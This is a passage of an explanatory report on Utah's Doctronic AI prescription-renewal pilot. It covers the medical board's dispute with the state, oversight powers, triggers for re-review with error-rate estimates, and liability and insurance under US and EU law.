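Reviewers can catch many more serious errors without extra work if they choose cases by risk. Suppose a service renews 1,000 prescriptions a month, of which 50 are for blood thinners. Instead of 100 random cases, reviewers could check all 50 blood thinner renewals and 50 of the others. They would then see every error involving a blood thinner, but only about 5% of the other renewals. They should still choose some cases at random, because the next serious fault may involve a drug everyone thought was safe.

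Linking the service to hospital records would help more. Reviewers could then examine every patient who went to an emergency department within 30 days of a renewal.

### The Utah Medical Licensing Board asks the state to stop

The dispute over Doctronic began before anyone had reported serious harm. Utah's medical board learned of the pilot after it had started, and its members complained to Zach Boyd, director of the state's AI office, at a meeting in March 2026. Dr Alan Smith, the board's chair, said, "I'm just very afraid that nothing's going to happen until we have some deaths," according to KUER's *Utah dismisses medical board call to halt its pioneering AI prescription program*. Boyd told the board that doctors could not opt out because the choice belonged to the patient.

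On 20 April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) wrote to the AI office to recommend immediate suspension "pending further discussion". Eight physicians and three physician assistants signed the letter. They supported the legislature's wish to explore AI but gave two main reasons for stopping this pilot:

- Each refill calls for clinical judgement about the dose, side effects, interactions and whether the drug still works. Without that assessment, a patient could stay on an outdated treatment for months or years.
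- The state had not consulted the board. People with medical training should review every such proposal before it starts, and neither AI nor financial motives should override this.

The board did not claim that the system had harmed anyone or point to a particular error. Its first argument described how refills should be handled, but the state could reply that busy doctors often approve them from a queue. Its second argument did not depend on how safe the system was.

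The state refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), Boyd and Mark Steinagel, who directs the Division of Professional Licensing, gave these reasons:

- A licensed physician still approved every renewal, so the pilot was already operating at the standard of care.
- Several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch, and the company had adopted many of their suggestions.
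- The system could not start drugs, change treatment or handle controlled substances, and it had to refer complex cases.
- The AI office received monthly reports and could change or cancel the pilot.
- The state had no financial interest in the company.

They also reminded the board that its role was advisory and objected that members had written the letter outside a public meeting, contrary to the intent of Utah's open meetings law. In a separate statement to KUER, the department said state law had not required it to consult the board.

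Physician approval was a good reason not to stop the pilot that week, but it will no longer apply in the second phase. The medical professionals' review of the plan is less reassuring because the letter did not include their conclusions. KUER asked the department for the conclusions and did not receive an immediate reply.

Daniel Aaron, a doctor and law professor at the University of Utah, told KUER that neither federal nor state checks were protecting patients. He wanted the state to suspend and redesign the pilot, partly because, with poor data collection, it could expose patients to risk without producing much knowledge. The advocacy group Public Citizen (2026) also supported suspension.

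### The proposal for a working group

The Utah Medical Board voted unanimously in public on 21 May to ratify its letter and enter it into the record, according to its *Meeting Minutes* (2026). The two members who represent the public had not signed the letter, and both explained why. The board then voted to meet with the AI office again.

At that meeting, on 18 June, the board heard from academic experts, the Utah Medical Association and the Federation of State Medical Boards. Dr Jonathan Olsen suggested a working group or another form of review. The Utah Medical Board's *Meeting Minutes* (2026) record that Smith asked whether the board had authority to propose one with the AI office. Steinagel explained the options, and a member of his staff asked for the names of anyone interested.

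*AI in Clinical Medicine* describes a Utah AI work group that would examine each system's proposed scope, evidence of competence and supervision plans, then make recommendations to the board. Since the board only advises the state, the group would have no power to stop a pilot.

Even so, the complaints seem to have had some effect. In *Healthcare AI*, a presentation to the board, the AI office listed independent checks of Doctronic's data, stronger health-record requirements and the removal of one drug. It also asked the board to help evaluate about 40 new proposals. The state continued its wider programme and approved Nolla's acne service in October, as Bruce reported in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026). In a July letter on the website of Public Citizen (2026), 11 organisations asked the Federation of State Medical Boards to push other boards to oppose AI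 renewals.

### Who had power and who had a voice

The signed agreement and the letters make it fairly clear who could have stopped the pilot:

| Person or body | What they could do |
|---|---|
| AI office | End the agreement at any time and for any reason, or require changes |
| Doctronic | End the agreement at any time and for any reason |
| Division of Professional Licensing | Advise on amendments and act against conduct outside the agreement, but not end the agreement by itself |
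| State legislature | Change the law on which the agreement depends |
| FDA | Act against the software if it is a device that needs authorisation |
| Pharmacist | Send an individual renewal to a Doctronic physician |
| Patient | Ask for a physician, or complain to the AI office |
| Doctor who first prescribed the drug | Advise the patient, but not opt out of the programme |
| Medical Licensing Board | Advise the state |

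Doctors can fairly object that the same office approved the pilot, wanted to learn from it and decided whether to suspend it, while the clinicians with the relevant training could only advise. Perrone described the pilot's overseers as five AI specialists, none of them a doctor, although the state also has an advisory group that includes clinicians.

Giving the board an unlimited veto would create the opposite problem, because its members belong to professions whose work the software might replace. It might work better to let the board suspend a pilot for 30 days if it gives written reasons, and then have an independent reviewer decide whether the pilot should continue.

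### Changes after approval

Michelle Mello, a professor of health policy and law at Stanford, worries that a system may end up doing much more than the state first approved. She has some influence on this, since *Healthcare AI* lists her as a member of the state's advisory group.

A clause in the agreement with Doctronic lets the AI office's director amend the company's plan in writing after consulting the Division. The clause does not require new evidence, public notice or the medical board's approval. The state used it well when it removed flecainide and made each group of drugs advance separately, but the director could also use it to add drugs or shorten a phase.

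The state should be able to add a safeguard the same day. It should publish the proposal and the evidence, and give the medical board time to comment, before it removes a safeguard, adds a drug or admits new patients.

Software updates raise the same concern, because a change control plan covers only the changes that the company expected.

### What should send a protocol back for review

In September 2025, the FDA asked for advice on how to monitor AI devices in real use, including what should trigger a reassessment, according to Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input On Real-World Performance Of AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2025). It would be best to agree on the triggers before launch, when nobody yet depends on the system. The numbers in this list are only examples.

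| Trigger | Response |
|---|---|
| A death or serious injury that the protocol may have caused | Clinicians approve every decision for similar patients until an independent reviewer has examined the case |
| Two serious errors in a month's random sample of 300 decisions | The company and the hospital investigate within a week |
| Three serious errors in that sample | Clinicians approve every decision again |
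| Reviewers catch fewer than half of the errors planted to test them | The hospital stops relying on recent clean results and reduces the reviewers' workload |
| The share of cases referred to clinicians rises or falls by a third | The company checks its data and whether the patients have changed |
| A change to the software or its underlying model outside the authorised plan | The company restores the old version or tests the new one before use |
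| A new drug, task or group of patients | The body that authorised the protocol reviews it again |
| A new safety warning about a drug | The system stops prescribing the drug until it follows the new advice |
| A missing or late safety report | The company enrols no new patients until the report arrives |

The limits of two and three errors are based on how often an acceptable system would reach them by chance. If the regulator accepts one serious error in 1,000 decisions, a system with exactly that error rate would still make two or more serious errors in about 4% of monthly samples of 300 decisions. Over a year, it would have a 36% chance of at least one such false alarm, so two errors should lead to an investigation and not a shutdown. It would reach three errors in only about 0.4% of months, or roughly 4% of years.

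If the true error rate rose to 1 in 100, a monthly sample would have an 80% chance of containing two or more errors and a 58% chance of three or more. These limits would detect such a large increase in errors within a few months. They would take much longer to detect a doubling from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 500, so serious individual cases need their own trigger.

### Who pays for the injury

*Utah's AI Prescription Experiment Faces Resistance From the Medical Establishment* (Reason, 2026) reported that Smith asked who would be liable if a refill hurt someone. The patient may have claims against several people, and each claim requires different proof.

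To win a negligence claim against a clinician, the patient normally has to prove that the care fell below a reasonable professional standard and that this caused the injury. In the heparin case, a doctor who approved 2,772 units an hour for a 70 kg man might well be negligent, because that is more than twice the usual rate. If the software had changed the rate overnight without anyone's approval, it would be much harder to blame the doctor.

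A hospital is usually liable for its employees' negligence. It can also be liable for its own, for example if it installed an update without testing it or ignored a nurse's earlier complaint. When an AI system contributes to an injury, a claim over the hospital's own negligence may fit better than one against the doctor, because the hospital chose the system and decided how many cases each doctor had to review.

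In a product liability claim, the patient sues the manufacturer and argues that the product was defective, perhaps because of its design or an inadequate warning. Confusing pounds with kilograms would be an unusually clear defect. Proving that a language model's choice of antidepressant was defective would be much harder, especially if the choice was reasonable for most similar patients.

In the United States, liability claims against a manufacturer depend partly on how the FDA reviewed the device. The Supreme Court held in *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) that premarket approval, the more demanding review, protects manufacturers from many state-law claims about a device's safety. A patient injured by a device with this approval may therefore find it harder to get compensation. Manufacturers generally lack this protection for devices with 510(k) clearance.

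### The European rules from December 2026

The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026. It explicitly counts software, including AI, as a product. An injured patient must prove the defect, the injury and the causal link between them, but not that the company was careless.

Its rules allow a court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence if the patient has a plausible claim. If technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove that the product was defective or caused the injury, the court can presume whichever is likely, though the company can try to rebut the presumption. The company also remains liable for defects that come from updates it controls, so the heparin software's maker could not avoid liability by showing that the original version was safe.

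Companies cannot use a contract to exclude or limit this liability to an injured person. National law, not the directive, governs negligence by a doctor or hospital. The Commission proposed a separate directive to make fault-based claims about AI easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025.

Great Britain still relies on the Consumer Protection Act 1987. The Act makes producers liable without proof of carelessness, but it is uncertain whether software by itself counts as a product.

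### Doctronic's malpractice cover

Doctronic has malpractice insurance that holds its AI to the same standard as a physician, Becker's Hospital Review reported when the pilot became public. This helps a patient who wins a claim, because an insurer may have more money than a small company. But the insurance pays only if Doctronic is liable, and Doctronic tried to avoid that liability in its terms of service.

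In its May memorandum, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy objected to a clause in the company's terms stating that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice". The terms also denied that the service created a doctor-patient relationship and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. At $4 a renewal, the cap would normally be $200, which might not cover one night in hospital. Courts might have refused to enforce some of these terms, but a patient who read them could easily have decided not to sue.

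The state proposed removing the malpractice clause and exempting AI renewals from the cap, reasoning that the system was exercising the kind of clinical judgement that exposes doctors to malpractice claims. *Healthcare AI* later listed changes to the terms that would clarify liability. It is odd that the state had not settled liability before patients used the service, since the agreement says it leaves patients' legal remedies intact.

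The agreement requires Doctronic to have sufficient financial resources but does not specify any malpractice cover. A better agreement would set a minimum amount of cover and require the insurer to tell the state if it cancelled the policy or refused a claim because an AI had made the decision. It would also specify who is liable when a physician's name appears on a renewal that the physician did not review in advance. The state has promised not to discipline that physician in most cases, but that does not stop a patient from suing.

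### How liability affects willingness to authorise

Clinicians may become more reluctant to overrule an AI system if they expect to be blamed when it turns out to be right. In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, Bernstein and colleagues (2025) asked members of the public to judge a hypothetical radiologist who had missed a brain bleed. About 73% sided with the patient when the AI had found the bleed, compared with 50% when the AI had missed it too. Doctors who know this may accept doubtful AI findings to protect themselves, which would weaken the independent check that their approval is supposed to provide.

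Hospitals have a reason to prefer systems that a regulator has authorised, because choosing one helps to show that they took care. They may also ask the developer to cover claims for harm caused by its software. A small developer may be unable to promise this, so hospitals could buy from large companies even when a smaller one has better evidence.

Members of a tribunal generally face no personal liability for authorising a treatment that goes badly. This lets them consider a desperate patient's interests without fearing a lawsuit, but they also face few consequences if they make a mistake. The doctor who carries out the treatment has less protection. The declaration in *Simms* made the treatment lawful, but it would not have excused a surgeon who performed it carelessly.

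US law generally protects the FDA from lawsuits over its policy judgements, so its officials are more likely to worry about public criticism. This can make a regulator cautious, because criticism tends to be stronger when an authorised device kills someone than when a delay denies people a useful one. A state office whose purpose is to encourage AI has more reason to say yes. Utah's contract also reduces the state's financial risk, because Doctronic must cover claims against the AI office and the licensing division that arise from its work in the pilot.

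Liability for injuries also gives companies a reason to test their software properly and to limit it to patients it can treat safely. But the fear of lawsuits can discourage a company from looking for harm, since its investigation might become evidence against it. Several countries deal with a similar problem in vaccination by compensating people for certain serious injuries without requiring them to prove fault. A similar fund for AI prescribing, paid for by a charge on each prescription, could compensate patients sooner. To keep companies careful, the charge should be higher for those whose systems cause more injuries.
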